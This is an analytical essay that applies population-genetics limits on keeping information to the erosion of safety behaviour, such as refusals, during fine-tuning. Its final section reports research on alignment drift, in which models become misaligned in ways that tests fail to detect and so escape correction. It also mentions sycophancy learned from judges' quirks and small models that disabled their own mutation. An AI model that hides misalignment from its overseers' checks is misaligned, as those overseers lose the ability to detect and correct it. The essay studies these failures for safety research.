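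Researchers had already found the same effect in theory. In a 2003 textbook chapter, David MacKay argued that recombination lets a population gain correct sites each generation in proportion to the square root of genome size, and that it raises the sustainable genome size from the order of 1/μ to 1/μ². Watkins showed in 2008 that a population without recombination cannot keep more than about ln(N)/μ bits, however strong selection is. Eigen's formula makes this plausible, because σ is at most N, which it reaches when a single organism produces the whole next generation. Going from a thousand organisms to a million only doubles the limit. Joel Peck and David Waxman also found, in 2010, that sexual populations can exceed the old limit on keeping information. Sequential fine-tuning produces a single line of descent with nothing to recombine, so the asexual limit seems more relevant to a model.

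The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that error correction offers another way around the limit. In the 1950s John von Neumann showed that a computer built from unreliable parts can work reliably, provided that the parts fail rarely enough and the machine corrects errors faster than they occur. With a good enough error-correcting code, a genome could in principle hold any amount of information at a fixed rate of copying errors. Yudkowsky agreed that evolution seems never to have found such a code. Developers don't have this problem, because they can store exact copies of old weights and training data.

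A further comment works through a case without a code, using a long string of bits that should all be 0. At every step, a repairer sets one wrong bit to 0, and then two random bits flip. If a share p of the string is wrong, the two flips add 2(1 − 2p) errors on average, because some of them correct wrong bits. The repairer removes one error per step, so the string settles where 2(1 − 2p) = 1, with a quarter of its bits wrong. With ten flips per step, 45% would be wrong. With one, the repairer could keep nearly the whole string correct. Small differences in the rate of damage therefore matter a great deal when that rate is close to the rate of repair.

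The string with a quarter of its bits wrong holds much less than three-quarters of its original information, because half of its bits would be right by chance. This difference between correct sites and information also explains how one bit of selection could fix several sites at once. Suppose a student must guess the answers to 100 true-or-false questions, and a friend who has seen the answers can send one bit. If the friend gives the answer to one question, the student's expected score rises from 50 to 50.5. If the friend reveals whether most of the answers are "true", the student can give the majority answer throughout and expect about 54. Both messages are one bit, but the second slightly improves the odds on every answer. Much of the 2007 dispute came from treating the number of correct sites as the number of bits.

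### Measuring information against a neutral baseline

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) avoids this confusion by measuring information against what would happen without selection. If many copies of a population evolved under identical conditions, genetic drift and mutation would lead them to different outcomes, which would form a probability distribution. The information due to selection, D, is the KL divergence of the distribution with selection from the neutral distribution, the one without selection.

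If a site has two alleles that mutate into each other equally often, each is present half the time without selection. The site holds 0.03 bits if selection makes the better allele present 60% of the time, 0.53 bits at 90%, and one bit at 100%. These values are the KL divergence of the allele distribution with selection from the distribution without it. In the example of the repaired string, each position is right 75% of the time, so it holds 0.19 bits. The same divergence is part of "free fitness", a quantity that resembles the objective used when training a model with a KL penalty.

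The outcome can be any of three things. It can be the state of the whole population, X, meaning the frequency of every genotype. It can be the genotype G of an organism picked at random, or that organism's phenotype Z, meaning some trait such as body size or the activity of a gene. Hledík and colleagues show that the information always satisfies

D(X) ≥ D(G) ≥ D(Z).

D(X) can exceed D(G) because selection can change how varied a population is without changing which genotypes are common on average. D(G) can exceed D(Z) because several genotypes may produce the same trait, the environment adds noise, or selection favours a genotype for reasons unrelated to that trait.

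Because of this ordering, any upper bound on D(X) also applies to D(G) and D(Z), so a bound proved for populations limits how precisely selection can shape a trait. Measuring a trait gives a lower bound on the information in the genome, which is usually too large to measure directly. Behavioural tests of a language model similarly measure traits, so the weights may hold more information than the tests reveal.

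### The cost of selection and the limit on gain

The theory also needs a measure of how much selection is taking place. Let x be the share of a genotype in the population and w its fitness divided by the population average. Hledík and colleagues define the cost of selection as

C = Σ x w log₂ w,

summed over genotypes. C is the KL divergence between choosing a parent with selection and choosing one at random. If half the organisms leave no offspring and the other half leave twice the average, C is 1 bit, matching the intuition behind the 2007 argument. If half are 10% fitter than average and half are 10% less fit, C is only 0.0072 bits.

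This cost can never be larger than a simple function of the load L:

C ≤ log₂[1/(1 − L)].

In the example where half the organisms fail to reproduce, L is 1/2 and the two sides are equal. In the 10% example, L is 0.09 and the formula gives a limit of 0.14 bits, about 19 times C. Load here compares the average organism with the fittest one present in the population, as Galeota-Sprung and colleagues argued it should in the dispute over the human genome. C also cannot exceed V/ln 2, where V is the variance of relative fitness, and is about half that when selection is weak.

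The paper's main theorem limits the information gained in one generation:

gain in D(X) ≤ kN × average C.

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The proof compares the population's entire history with and without selection. The divergence between these two histories equals the initial information plus selection's contribution in each generation. It also equals the final information plus selection's influence on the path the population took to its final state. That influence cannot be negative, so the final information cannot exceed the initial information plus all the contributions. In each generation kN parents are drawn, and selection contributes C bits per draw, which gives the formula.

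The factor N makes the new limit much looser than the old one. In an asexual population of 1,000 with C = 0.01, selection could gain up to 10 bits per generation, compared with 0.01 under the early theory. Both limits can be right in their own settings. Without selection, a new allele carried by one organism out of 100 has a 1% chance of eventually spreading to everyone. Selection could make this certain by letting only the carrier reproduce. This has a cost of 6.6 bits and yields 6.6 bits of information, a one-to-one ratio, as Kimura's and Worden's limits would suggest. Gentle selection that raises the allele's chance slightly above 1% yields much less information in total, but can yield up to N bits per unit of cost. Strong selection is less efficient because most of its cost goes into making the allele spread quickly, while the final information depends only on whether it spreads at all.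 The early limits missed this difference because they were based on models without chance, in which a favoured allele always spreads to everyone.

*Selection As Noisy Channel* derives a related limit by treating selection as a message and genetic drift as noise. The channel's approximate capacity is ½ ln(1 + NV) nats per generation. When NV is small, this is about NV/2, the same as N times C for an asexual population under weak selection. When NV is large, it grows only logarithmically, far below the limit that Hledík and colleagues prove. The formula approximates the frequency of a single allele by a bell curve, so it is better treated as a useful illustration than as a competing bound.

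Hledík and colleagues illustrate their bound with humans. If the effective population size is 10,000 and C is 0.03, selection could gain up to 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations could add 600 million bits, or 10% of the human genome's maximum capacity. They doubt that this happened, since some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changes in the environment would have reversed some of the gains. The bound is too loose to tell us much about how fast any actual species evolved, but it removes the old reason for thinking that evolution must gain information at about one bit per generation.

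The theorem does not limit how much information a population can keep, so a limit on that requires a different argument. At equilibrium, D(X) no longer changes, so the gain is zero, but C stays positive because selection still has to remove new mutations. The inequality then reduces to zero being no larger than a positive number, which is true whether the genome holds ten bits or ten billion.

### What it costs to keep information

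For this, Hledík and colleagues start with a single site and work out how much information it holds at equilibrium for each unit of cost, meaning one bit of C per generation. When selection is strong (Ns much greater than 1), the better allele is nearly always present and the site holds close to one bit. New harmful mutations arise Nμ times per generation, and removing each costs about 1/(N ln 2). The average cost is therefore μ/ln 2, and selection keeps

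ln(2)/μ bits per unit of cost.

This is the old 1/μ rule in another form. It does not depend on population size because a larger population has more mutations to remove, but each removal takes proportionally less selection.

When selection is weak (Ns much less than 1) and mutations are rare, the better allele's average frequency is about Ns/2 above one half. The site then holds only N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits, but the cost is also tiny, about Nμs²/(2 ln 2). Dividing one by the other gives N/μ. Allowing for more frequent mutation changes this to

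N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)] bits per unit of cost.

Weak selection requires little variation in fitness on average, because drift leaves every organism with the same allele at the site most of the time. Selection still stores information because, over long periods, the population carries the better allele slightly more often than the worse one.

If Nμ is large, the formula reduces to 1/(4μ²), a result that Watkins had derived earlier. Wei Dai's simulations, in which Nμ mostly ranged from 30 to 140, showed the same dependence on μ. Selection on the whole organism was strong, but its effect on each site was small, so the inverse-square law that puzzled people in 2007 was a special case of the weak-selection law.

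| Conditions | Information kept | N = 100, μ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong selection on each site | ln(2)/μ bits per unit of cost | 6,900 |
| Weak selection on each site, with recombination | up to N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)] bits per unit of cost | 960,000 |
| No recombination | about ln(N)/μ bits in total, at any cost | 46,000 |

*Scaling laws reported by Hledík and colleagues. The last row is a total, so it is not directly comparable with the other two.*

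One weakly selected site is of little use to an organism, so the simulation modelled a trait that depends on 1,000 of them. The population had 40 haploid organisms, a mutation rate of 0.0005 (Nμ = 0.02) and free recombination. Each beneficial allele multiplied fitness by 1.01, so Ns was 0.4, weak enough for chance to outweigh selection at any single site. The organisms started with random genomes containing about 500 beneficial alleles each, and this number rose under selection and then fluctuated around a higher level. The simulation ran for 5,000 generations to settle, and the measurements covered the next 200,000.

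At equilibrium, the trait held 88 bits and required 0.0012 bits of selection per generation to maintain them. This is about 71,000 bits held for each bit of selection per generation, close to the formula's prediction of 74,000. Holding 88 bits under strong selection with the same mutation rate would require about 0.063 bits of selection per generation, more than 50 times as much.

The 88 bits are spread over 1,000 sites, or 0.088 bits per site, which means that each site has the better allele about 67% of the time. An average organism therefore has the wrong allele at about 330 sites. The trait as a whole is still far from random. With no selection, the number of beneficial alleles would average 500 with a standard deviation of about 16, so a value near 670 is about 11 standard deviations above that average. Selection can thus closely control the total number of beneficial alleles even though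 the allele at any given site is unreliable.

The sites that worried Kondrashov, where slightly harmful mutations accumulate almost freely, are also the ones where keeping a bit of information takes the least selection. Selection can't correct each of these sites, but it can shift thousands of them slightly and so have a large effect on a trait they all contribute to. If an organism's survival requires 88 particular sites to be correct, however, 88 bits spread across thousands of sites are no substitute for strong selection at those 88. The same would hold for a language model. A general tendency towards politeness could survive many small errors, but a rule against helping with nerve agents has to work every time.

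The simulations also show how selection on one site interferes with selection on others. In a larger version with 10,000 sites and recombination, the sites behaved almost independently as long as the total cost of selection stayed below about 0.1 bits per generation. Above that, good alleles were increasingly lost because they were in genomes with bad ones. The population kept less information under extremely strong selection than under moderate selection, because extremely strong selection removed useful variation along with the errors. Without recombination, the population kept less information at every cost.

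None of these results is a general limit on how much information a population can keep. Hledík and colleagues write that a bound like the one on gain "seems to be out of reach for now". They do not know whether some other form of selection could keep more per unit of cost than weak selection with recombination does. Their best formula also does not constrain real organisms much. With a population of 10,000 and a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, it allows about a trillion bits per unit of cost, while the human genome could hold at most six billion. Linkage between sites, interactions between genes and genome size probably limit real organisms more.

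### Work since 2022

The question remains open in Hledík's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Genetic information and biological optimization*, which reprints the 2022 paper with small changes in wording and again claims a proof only for the rate of gain. The thesis also includes a new study of how much information organisms need to switch genes on and off correctly. In that study, larger populations reach higher fitness by keeping more information, so the amount an organism "needs" depends partly on how much its population can maintain.

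Palpal-latoc and Vega (2026), in *Quasilocalization under coupled mutation-selection dynamics*, come closer to a theory of keeping information, but for a narrower case. They use Eigen's model, with an infinite population and no recombination, and find that how concentrated the population is on a few genotypes at equilibrium depends mainly on the variance of the genotypes' effective growth rates divided by the square of the average mutation rate. The higher this ratio, the more concentrated the population. In numerical tests, the predicted logarithm of the ratio had a median error within 10%. The relation covers a wide range of fitness patterns, whereas the classic error threshold assumes a single peak. But it is an approximation, and its infinite population excludes genetic drift, which accounts for the efficiency of weak selection in Hledík's results.

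Palpal-latoc and Vega also warn that concentration is not always due to selection. If mutation produces some genotypes more often than others, the population can cluster on them even when all are equally fit. Comparing that population with a perfectly even spread would overestimate the information gained through selection. Hledík and colleagues avoid this error by comparing the population with one that has the same mutation but no selection.

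Researchers disagree about how to measure this information. Geneticists often count the sites where a mutation would do harm and assign two bits to each. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, show that this can greatly overestimate the information when genes interact. Their example is a standard model in which the effect of every site depends on all the others. A population starts with a random genome of five million sites and improves by one beneficial mutation at a time until, after about 17 mutations, no single change can help. Any change at any site would then be harmful, so counting sites gives ten million bits, although selection has altered only about 17 sites.

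Peck and Waxman propose measuring the information in a well-adapted organism by how rare such organisms are among all possible ones. If Ω types are possible and Q of them are at least as fit as the organism, its information is log₂(Ω/Q), to within four bits. If only one type in a million is at least as fit, the organism has about 20 bits, however many of its sites are sensitive to mutation. For the same reason, sensitivity to damage is a poor measure of the information stored in a neural network. Even if fine-tuning could disrupt refusals by changing any one of a million weights, it would not follow that safety training had stored a million bits in them.

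## Translating the theory to fine-tuning

A language model has no sites, mutations or populations, so applying genetic theory to fine-tuning requires deciding which part of training corresponds to each genetic quantity. The table gives one possible set of matches. In the table, "gradient" means the direction of change in the weights that would most quickly reduce the error on the current data, and "checkpoint" means a saved copy of a model's weights.

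| Population genetics | Fine-tuning | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Site | One behaviour in one kind of context, such as declining to write malware for a user who claims to be a security researcher | Poorly. The tester decides where one behaviour ends and the next begins, and many behaviours may depend on the same weights. |
| Mutation | Disturbance of existing behaviour by gradients from a new task | Partly. The amount of damage may be steady, but its direction depends on the task. |
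| Selection | Feedback that favours the intended behaviour | Well for rewards and comparisons. Less well for demonstrations, which can show a model an answer it would never have produced. |
| Load | Capability or helpfulness given up to keep the behaviour | Poorly. This is a price of repair, whereas load is harm from damage. |
| Population size | Number of candidate answers compared | Poorly. The candidates come from one model and leave no descendants. |
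| Recombination | Merging the weights of separately trained models | Partly. Merging usually averages two settings instead of choosing one. |
| Migration from an unmutated population | Replay of stored examples from earlier training | Well. Both bring in undamaged material from outside. |
| Stored seed | Saved checkpoint | Very well. A copied file is exact and does not age. |

The closest equivalent of genetic load would be the model's shortfall in safe behaviour. Lost helpfulness, such as over-refusal, is more like the cost of selection. It limits how far a company can train for refusals, because users will eventually leave, just as a species' number of offspring limits how strong selection can be.

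Feedback also differs from natural selection because it can favour the wrong thing. Fitness is whatever leaves offspring, but a reward is usually a stand-in for what developers want. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between training on the stand-in and training on the real goal grows exponentially with the reward's error.

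In genetics, a large population reduces the effect of chance. In training, batch size does this more directly than the number of candidates. A batch is the set of examples the procedure averages over before changing the weights, and a larger batch gives a less noisy gradient. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative essay, argues that pre-training stalls when noise hides the remaining signal, and that reducing the noise lets the model learn finer distinctions. This resembles the rule that selection fails at a site where Ns is well below 1. The model may never learn a preference that is weak compared with the noise, however many updates favour it.

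Without merging, the limits on asexual populations apply to fine-tuned models. Merging could in principle restore lost behaviour. If two copies of a model lose different refusals in separate fine-tuning runs, a merged model might have both sets of refusals. Hintze cites recent work on populations of models whose weights researchers merge and mutate.

### A balance between two rates

Suppose a developer tests a model on a large, fixed set of behaviours and finds that a share x of them is intact. The next update breaks a fraction u of the intact behaviours. Meanwhile upkeep, such as new safety feedback or replay, repairs a fraction r of those that were already broken. The new share is

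x′ = x(1 − u) + r(1 − x).

At equilibrium x′ equals x, which means that as many behaviours break as upkeep repairs: ux = r(1 − x). Solving for x gives

x = r/(r + u).

The broken share is u/(r + u), or about u/r when u is much smaller than r. This approximation has the same form as the genetic result q = μ/s. The genetic formula gives the share of organisms with a particular site broken, whereas u/r gives the share of behaviours broken within one model, so it needs no population.

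With u = 0.02 and r = 0.2, about 91% of behaviours are intact at equilibrium. The distance from equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − u − r, or 0.78, at each update. A model that starts fully intact falls to 91.7% after ten updates and hardly falls further. Without upkeep, it would fall to 82% after ten updates and 50% after 34, and would keep falling.

Haldane's finding that load does not depend on the strength of selection also has a counterpart in fine-tuning. In a set of 10,000 behaviours with the same u, upkeep repairs 182 behaviours per update at r = 0.2 and 195 at r = 0.8. The amount of repair work depends almost entirely on the rate of damage. Better upkeep does reduce the number of broken behaviours, from 909 to 244.

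The two-rate balance stops matching the genetic formula when damage is heavy. In the basic haploid model, a working allele comes only from organisms that already carry it, so it disappears once μ exceeds s. In the two-rate balance, repair comes from outside, as with migration, so x stays above zero for any positive r.

Which version fits fine-tuning depends on the type of feedback. A demonstration can restore a behaviour that the model has lost completely. A reward can only reinforce answers that the model still gives now and then. Suppose x stands for how often a model gives the safe answer, and repair is proportional to x as well as to 1 − x. Then

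x′ = x(1 − u) + rx(1 − x),

and the equilibrium is 1 − u/r, or zero if u is at least as large as r. For r = 0.2 and u = 0.02, the two versions give nearly the same result, 91% and 90%. At u = 0.1 they give 67% and 50%. At u = 0.2, repair from outside still keeps half of the behaviour, while repair that relies on surviving good answers keeps none of it. A developer who uses only rewards could therefore see a gradual decline turn into a complete loss.

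### An information budget for feedback

The two-rate balance takes r as given. Calculating how much feedback a given r requires means counting bits. A person or program that picks one of n outputs supplies at most log₂(n) bits, because there are only n possible choices. That is at most 1 bit for picking the better of two answers and at most 4 bits for picking the best of 16.

Suppose that feedback supplies at most B bits per update and that the model holds K bits about its intended behaviour. If an update erases a fraction u of the items and the developer can tell which ones are missing, it destroys uK bits. The amount held can stay steady only if B is at least that large, so

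K ≤ B/u.

Damage takes more feedback to repair if nobody can see where it is. Suppose each item is a yes-or-no matter, such as whether to answer a certain kind of request, and an update flips a fraction u of them. Feedback must now also convey which items flipped. Among K items there are roughly 2 to the power Kh(u) likely patterns of damage, where

h(u) = −u log₂ u − (1 − u) log₂(1 − u)

is the binary entropy, the average information in a yes-or-no outcome that has probability u. Identifying the right pattern takes about Kh(u) bits, so

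K ≤ B/h(u).

With 1,000 binary comparisons per update and u = 0.02, the limit is 50,000 bits for visible erasures and about 7,100 bits for unseen flips. With unseen flips, around 141 items change at each update, and finding and correcting each one takes about 7 bits. Even the larger limit, about 6 kilobytes, is tiny compared with a model's weights.

This budget is a heuristic, and no one has proved it for real language models. It rests on several assumptions:

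- New feedback is the only source of repair, with no stored examples or checkpoints.
- Every bit of feedback is new and concerns the damage.
- The items are independent, so that information about one doesn't help with another.
- Each update damages the same fraction of items, whatever the task.
- For the limit on unseen flips, the developer wants every item corrected every time.

Relaxing the last assumption helps somewhat. If the developer accepts that 10% of the items are wrong, the same 1,000 bits could maintain up to about 20,500 items, though these would hold only 10,900 bits in total. In the extreme case, each item is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Random flips multiply this small advantage by 1 − 2u, and the information an item carries is proportional to the square of the advantage, so an update destroys a fraction 4u(1 − u) of the total. The limit is then B divided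 by this fraction, or about 12,800 bits. As with weak selection in genetics, feedback can maintain more information when that information is spread over many unreliable items.

Reaching even 7,100 bits would be difficult. A behaviour that has a 98% chance of being intact will probably pass a test, so the result carries only 0.14 bits. A thousand such tests supply 141 bits, just enough to maintain the 1,000 behaviours tested. To get a full bit per test, a developer would need tests that fail half the time, such as one that checks 34 behaviours at once and records only whether any is broken.

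### How much information real feedback carries

The essay *bits per sample* gives formulas for two kinds of feedback. If a model would have given the correct answer with probability p, seeing that answer in a demonstration supplies −log₂ p bits. Learning only whether its own answer was right supplies at most h(p) bits on average. The values differ most when the model is usually wrong:

| Chance that the model is right | Demonstration | Pass or fail |
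|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |

*Calculated from the formulas in* bits per sample.

Pass-or-fail feedback on a well-behaved model therefore carries little information. If a model already refuses 99% of a certain type of harmful request, at least 12 results are needed to supply one bit. Pass-or-fail results also carry very little information once a behaviour has almost vanished, and demonstrations are then far more useful.

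Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own outputs, supplies little information by published estimates. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts one bit per answer. At that rate, a run with about 10,000 maths problems and 32 answers per problem supplies at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with 5.3 million answers, received at most 5.3 million bits. These are upper limits because an answer supplies a full bit only if the model is right half the time.

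As a test, Thinking Machines used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In reinforcement learning, training about 3 million added weights worked as well as training all 8 billion weights of a Llama model. This fits the low estimate but doesn't confirm it, since 3 million weights can store much more than 320,000 bits.

Longer tasks supply even less information per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks on which a model writes more than a million tokens before it is graded as a success or failure, so training supplies less than one bit per million tokens.

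Human comparisons are the main source of feedback about values. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* estimates that each comparison carries 1 to 2 bits. That must be a maximum, and a simple choice between two answers can't carry more than 1 bit. People's mistakes lower the figure. If they choose correctly 90% of the time, a comparison carries 0.53 bits about which answer is better, and the two limits in the example fall from 50,000 and 7,100 bits to about 26,600 and 3,800.

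For the hardest cases, the figure may be close to zero. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models people who notice only part of the difference between two answers. Someone who ignores what matters chooses at random, so each choice has a full bit of entropy but carries no information about which answer is better. When attention is low, information is proportional to the square of attention, so a tenth of the attention gives a hundredth of the information. By Xing's formula, if people choose the better answer 52.5% of the time, identifying it with a 5% chance of error takes at least 324 comparisons. People might do this badly when a misleading answer reads well.

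Xing also examined 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. Circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, were more common than random variation would explain (p = 0.008). No single quality score per model can represent such preferences. Uneven attention would produce them, but Xing acknowledges that pooling different users and questions could too.

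Collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not fix the problem and could make it worse. Cao argues that once a model has learned the useful signal in human judgements, further training fits the judges' quirks instead, which could explain some sycophancy.

### Objections to the analogy

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) makes the broadest case against such comparisons. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted jump in AI capabilities that leaves alignment behind, much as human abilities outgrew the purposes for which they evolved. Pope argues that the human jump happened because culture let people pass on some of what they learned, whereas for most of evolutionary history an animal's learning was lost when it died. A brain that makes two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, so culture could accumulate knowledge far faster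 than genes, even if only a tiny fraction survived. AI developers don't run billions of learning steps and then discard the results, so AI development lacks the condition that made the human jump possible. Pope concludes that forecasters should not appeal to evolution at all, even as an illustration, if the evolutionary mechanism is absent from AI development.

Mutation-selection balance passes this test only in a limited sense. In its mechanism, each update destroys a share of what the model holds, and upkeep restores a limited amount. The equations contain nothing specific to genes, so they apply wherever both conditions hold. But by the same standard, results from bacteria and viruses are no evidence about the size of u or r in a language model. Those values have to come from fine-tuning experiments.

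A more specific objection is that mutations arise without regard to their effects, while training calculates gradients to serve a purpose. Several papers do connect gradient descent, the standard training method, with evolution. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) shows that making small random changes to a network's weights, and accepting or rejecting them according to the error, amounts on average to a form of gradient descent. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023) establishes a similar equivalence for a class of evolutionary algorithms linked to population genetics. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both natural selection and gradient descent as

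Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

The change in the parameters θ is a force f towards better performance, rescaled by M, plus a systematic bias b and random noise ξ. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) works out how much noise gradient descent needs to simulate asexual evolution accurately.

In all of these results, following the gradient corresponds to selection, so they don't support treating new-task gradients as mutation. Fine-tuning on maths is more like selection for maths ability, and lost refusals are a side effect, like the losses in Lenski's bacteria. This is a serious flaw in the table, but it matters less for the two-rate balance, which requires only that updates break a steady fraction of old behaviour. Training can improve the rewarded task while changing other behaviour in no consistent direction. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* reports that when models of the same type learned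 the same unfamiliar task from different random seeds, their written reasoning drifted in different directions and became less legible to the other models. This defence of the two-rate balance fails when the new task itself rewards unsafe behaviour. A dataset of assistants that never refuse would push every refusal the same way, and u would then depend on how much the model gained by complying.

Demonstrations carry far more than one bit, but most of that information concerns wording. If a model gives each token of a 200-token refusal a probability of one half, the text supplies 200 bits. If the model already refuses such requests 80% of the time, the fact that refusal is correct accounts for only 0.32 of them. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* makes a similar point about capabilities. Reinforcement learning can bring large gains in as few as ten steps, and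 does better than supervised training on a model's own successful answers, even though the latter supplies many more bits. The essay's explanation is that the few bits in a reward all concern success. The budget B should therefore count only information about the intended behaviour, a quantity that is hard to measure and much smaller than the number of bits in the text.

A stronger objection is that developers keep checkpoints. Restoring last month's weights brings back every refusal lost since then, so the losses are not irreversible as they are in Muller's ratchet. Exact copying can also stop evolution. Hintze let small models copy and mutate their own weights, and in 12 populations the same two-character error disabled the line of code that caused the mutations. The copies then stayed identical to their parents for 20 generations. But restoring a checkpoint also deletes what the model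 has learned since, and repeating the new training is likely to repeat the damage.

A developer can do better by using the old model as a teacher, since it can produce any number of safe answers, such as refusals of familiar requests, for the new model to copy. This breaks the first assumption of the budget and can raise B greatly. The budget then applies mainly to behaviour the old model can't demonstrate, such as how to act with a tool that didn't exist when it was trained or under a policy that has since changed.

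Selection acts on populations, but a line of fine-tuned models usually has only one member at a time. Frank shows that the same law describes both the average of a population and a single set of parameters, because the size of a step depends only on the terms in the equation, not on the number of individuals. Results about average change can therefore apply to fine-tuning. Results that depend on population size (N), such as the speed of the ratchet or the onset of meltdown, have no clear equivalent until someone identifies what corresponds to N in fine-tuning.

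The strongest objection to the budget is that one lesson can govern many behaviours. If a single internal switch controls 1,000 refusals, the model needs only one bit to hold them all, and one comparison might restore them. The budget limits the number of independent bits but puts little limit on the number of behaviours. Shared control also changes the risk. If 1,000 independent refusals each have a 2% chance of breaking, an update will break about 20 of them, give or take 4. If they share a switch with the same chance of breaking, an update has a 2% chance of breaking all of them and otherwise breaks none. The average loss is the same, but a developer would get no warning. Researchers would need to take measurements inside models to find out whether refusals share such a switch.

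Abilities can also reappear when feedback carries no information. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained versions of the open model OLMo-2 on maths problems with randomly assigned rewards. One version started at 13.5% accuracy. In 16 runs on answers generated by an earlier version, it gained 4.5 points on average, and the best run reached 80%. The earlier version gained only 0.6 points on average from the same answers and rewards. Picking the best of 16 runs uses up to 4 bits of information, so the 80% result relied on some feedback, but the average gains needed no information about which answers were correct. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later version already had abilities it wasn't fully using.

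Refusals may behave similarly, since models relearn safe behaviour faster than they first learned it. Restoring a dormant behaviour could take far fewer bits than installing it did. The budget can only limit behaviour that has actually been lost from the weights.

### Predictions

Because so much depends on whether the assumptions hold, the model is useful mainly for the predictions it makes about fine-tuning experiments.

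Without upkeep, each update of similar size should remove the same proportion of the remaining safe behaviour. At u = 0.02, the intact share would fall from 100% to 98%, then to 96%, and to 82% after ten updates. If a few fragile behaviours break early and the rest are robust, losses should slow faster than this. If earlier damage makes further damage easier, losses should speed up.

Without upkeep, the order of tasks should not matter. If one task breaks 10% of intact behaviours and another breaks 30%, then 63% survive in either order, since 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.7 × 0.9. With upkeep, order matters slightly, because upkeep has more time to repair the damage from earlier tasks. With r = 0.2, 65% would be intact if the more harmful task came last and 69% if it came first. A much larger effect of order would mean that tasks interact in ways a fixed u cannot describe.

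With steady upkeep, safe behaviour should settle at a level that depends only on the ratio of damage (u) to repair (r). A very safe model and a damaged one should end up at the same level under the same regime. Doubling both u and r should leave that level unchanged, though the model would reach it sooner. A model that keeps declining under constant upkeep would count against the theory, as would one that stays wherever it started.

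Behaviour that feedback does not cover should decay even while the behaviour it does cover holds steady. Hintze found this in a lineage of small models that passed on 100 facts as lines of text. At each step the fitter of two offspring continued the line, but knowledge of the facts did not count towards fitness. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 lines had changed, a loss of about 0.1% per step, and the model still answered 84 of the questions about the facts correctly. Each generation was trained from scratch on copied text, so this rate can't be used to predict how fast behaviour would decay under fine-tuning. The equivalent test for a deployed model would be to give regular feedback on refusals but none on, say, flattery or honesty under pressure, and to measure all three after every update.

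## Simulations of drift under selection

The 100 facts in Hintze's lineage decayed because reproduction did not depend on them. In a companion lineage, it depended on a simple game in which an agent must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The first model's instructions handled 47.5% of the 80 test cases correctly. The lineage reached 80% by step 8 and 100% by step 107.

Content that was not selected for drifted in every lineage. One lineage carried a short story that the models copied but never used. Over 300 steps, the story shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes, and its meaning moved steadily away from the original. This was only partly chance, because a shorter story took fewer resources to copy and that lineage was selected for efficient copying. In the game-playing lineage, a change at step 97 damaged the part of the program that produced new variants of the instructions. The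 lineage had needed that part to reach its score, but the score did not measure it.

In the experiment where models copied and mutated their own weights, Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Among models that could still reproduce, average scores rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, then stalled. At the highest rate, most populations died out in a mutational meltdown, and the survivors included the 12 that had disabled their own mutation. To prevent this, Hintze gave zero fitness to any offspring identical to its parent, and all 80 new populations died out.

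The random changes damaged the ability to reproduce as well as the ability to play, and most changes that had any effect were harmful. Fine-tuning follows a gradient, so these meltdowns can't be used to predict its effects. The models were also tiny, with about 10,000 weights in the inheritance experiment. The lineages better support a more modest claim, that selection for one function does not protect the others, though Hintze ran only one lineage of each kind.

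### Flaws that tests do not detect

Developers may think their feedback covers a whole behaviour when it covers only the part their tests can measure. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine what happens to the unmeasured part. Their Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an initially aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed, unreliable measures.

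Selection does not act on flaws that a test cannot detect. In the haploid theory, such a flaw has a selection coefficient of s = 0, so it keeps spreading unless something reverses it.

This does not explain why undetected changes should lead towards misalignment. Clymer and colleagues start from the idea that alignment is a very specific state, like the warmth of a pot in a cold room, and that random changes tend to destroy specific states. They then raise an objection. A model that is misaligned but passes every test is also in a very specific state, so why would models drift into that state and not out of it? One possible answer is the counting argument, which has three premises:

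- Far more settings of a model's weights produce hidden misalignment than produce alignment, among settings that do equally well in training.
- A path connects the two kinds of setting without passing through any that do badly in training. Otherwise training would push the model back.
- After many training steps, models tend to end up in the larger region, wherever they started.

Clymer and colleagues know of no tests of these premises.

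A simulation of how fast drift might happen starts with 10,000 agents, all aligned. Each agent has its own probability of becoming misaligned at any step, and its misalignment would be either detectable or undetectable. After each step, developers remove the misaligned agents they can detect and replace them with new aligned agents, drawing both traits from those in the current population. Undetectable agents stay in the population permanently once they become misaligned.

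Alignment fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so it fell about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Drift slows because the agents most prone to it drift first. After t steps, most of the agents still aligned take longer than about t steps to drift. The chance that a given one drifts at the next step is then roughly 1/t, and adding up 1/t over many steps gives a logarithm.

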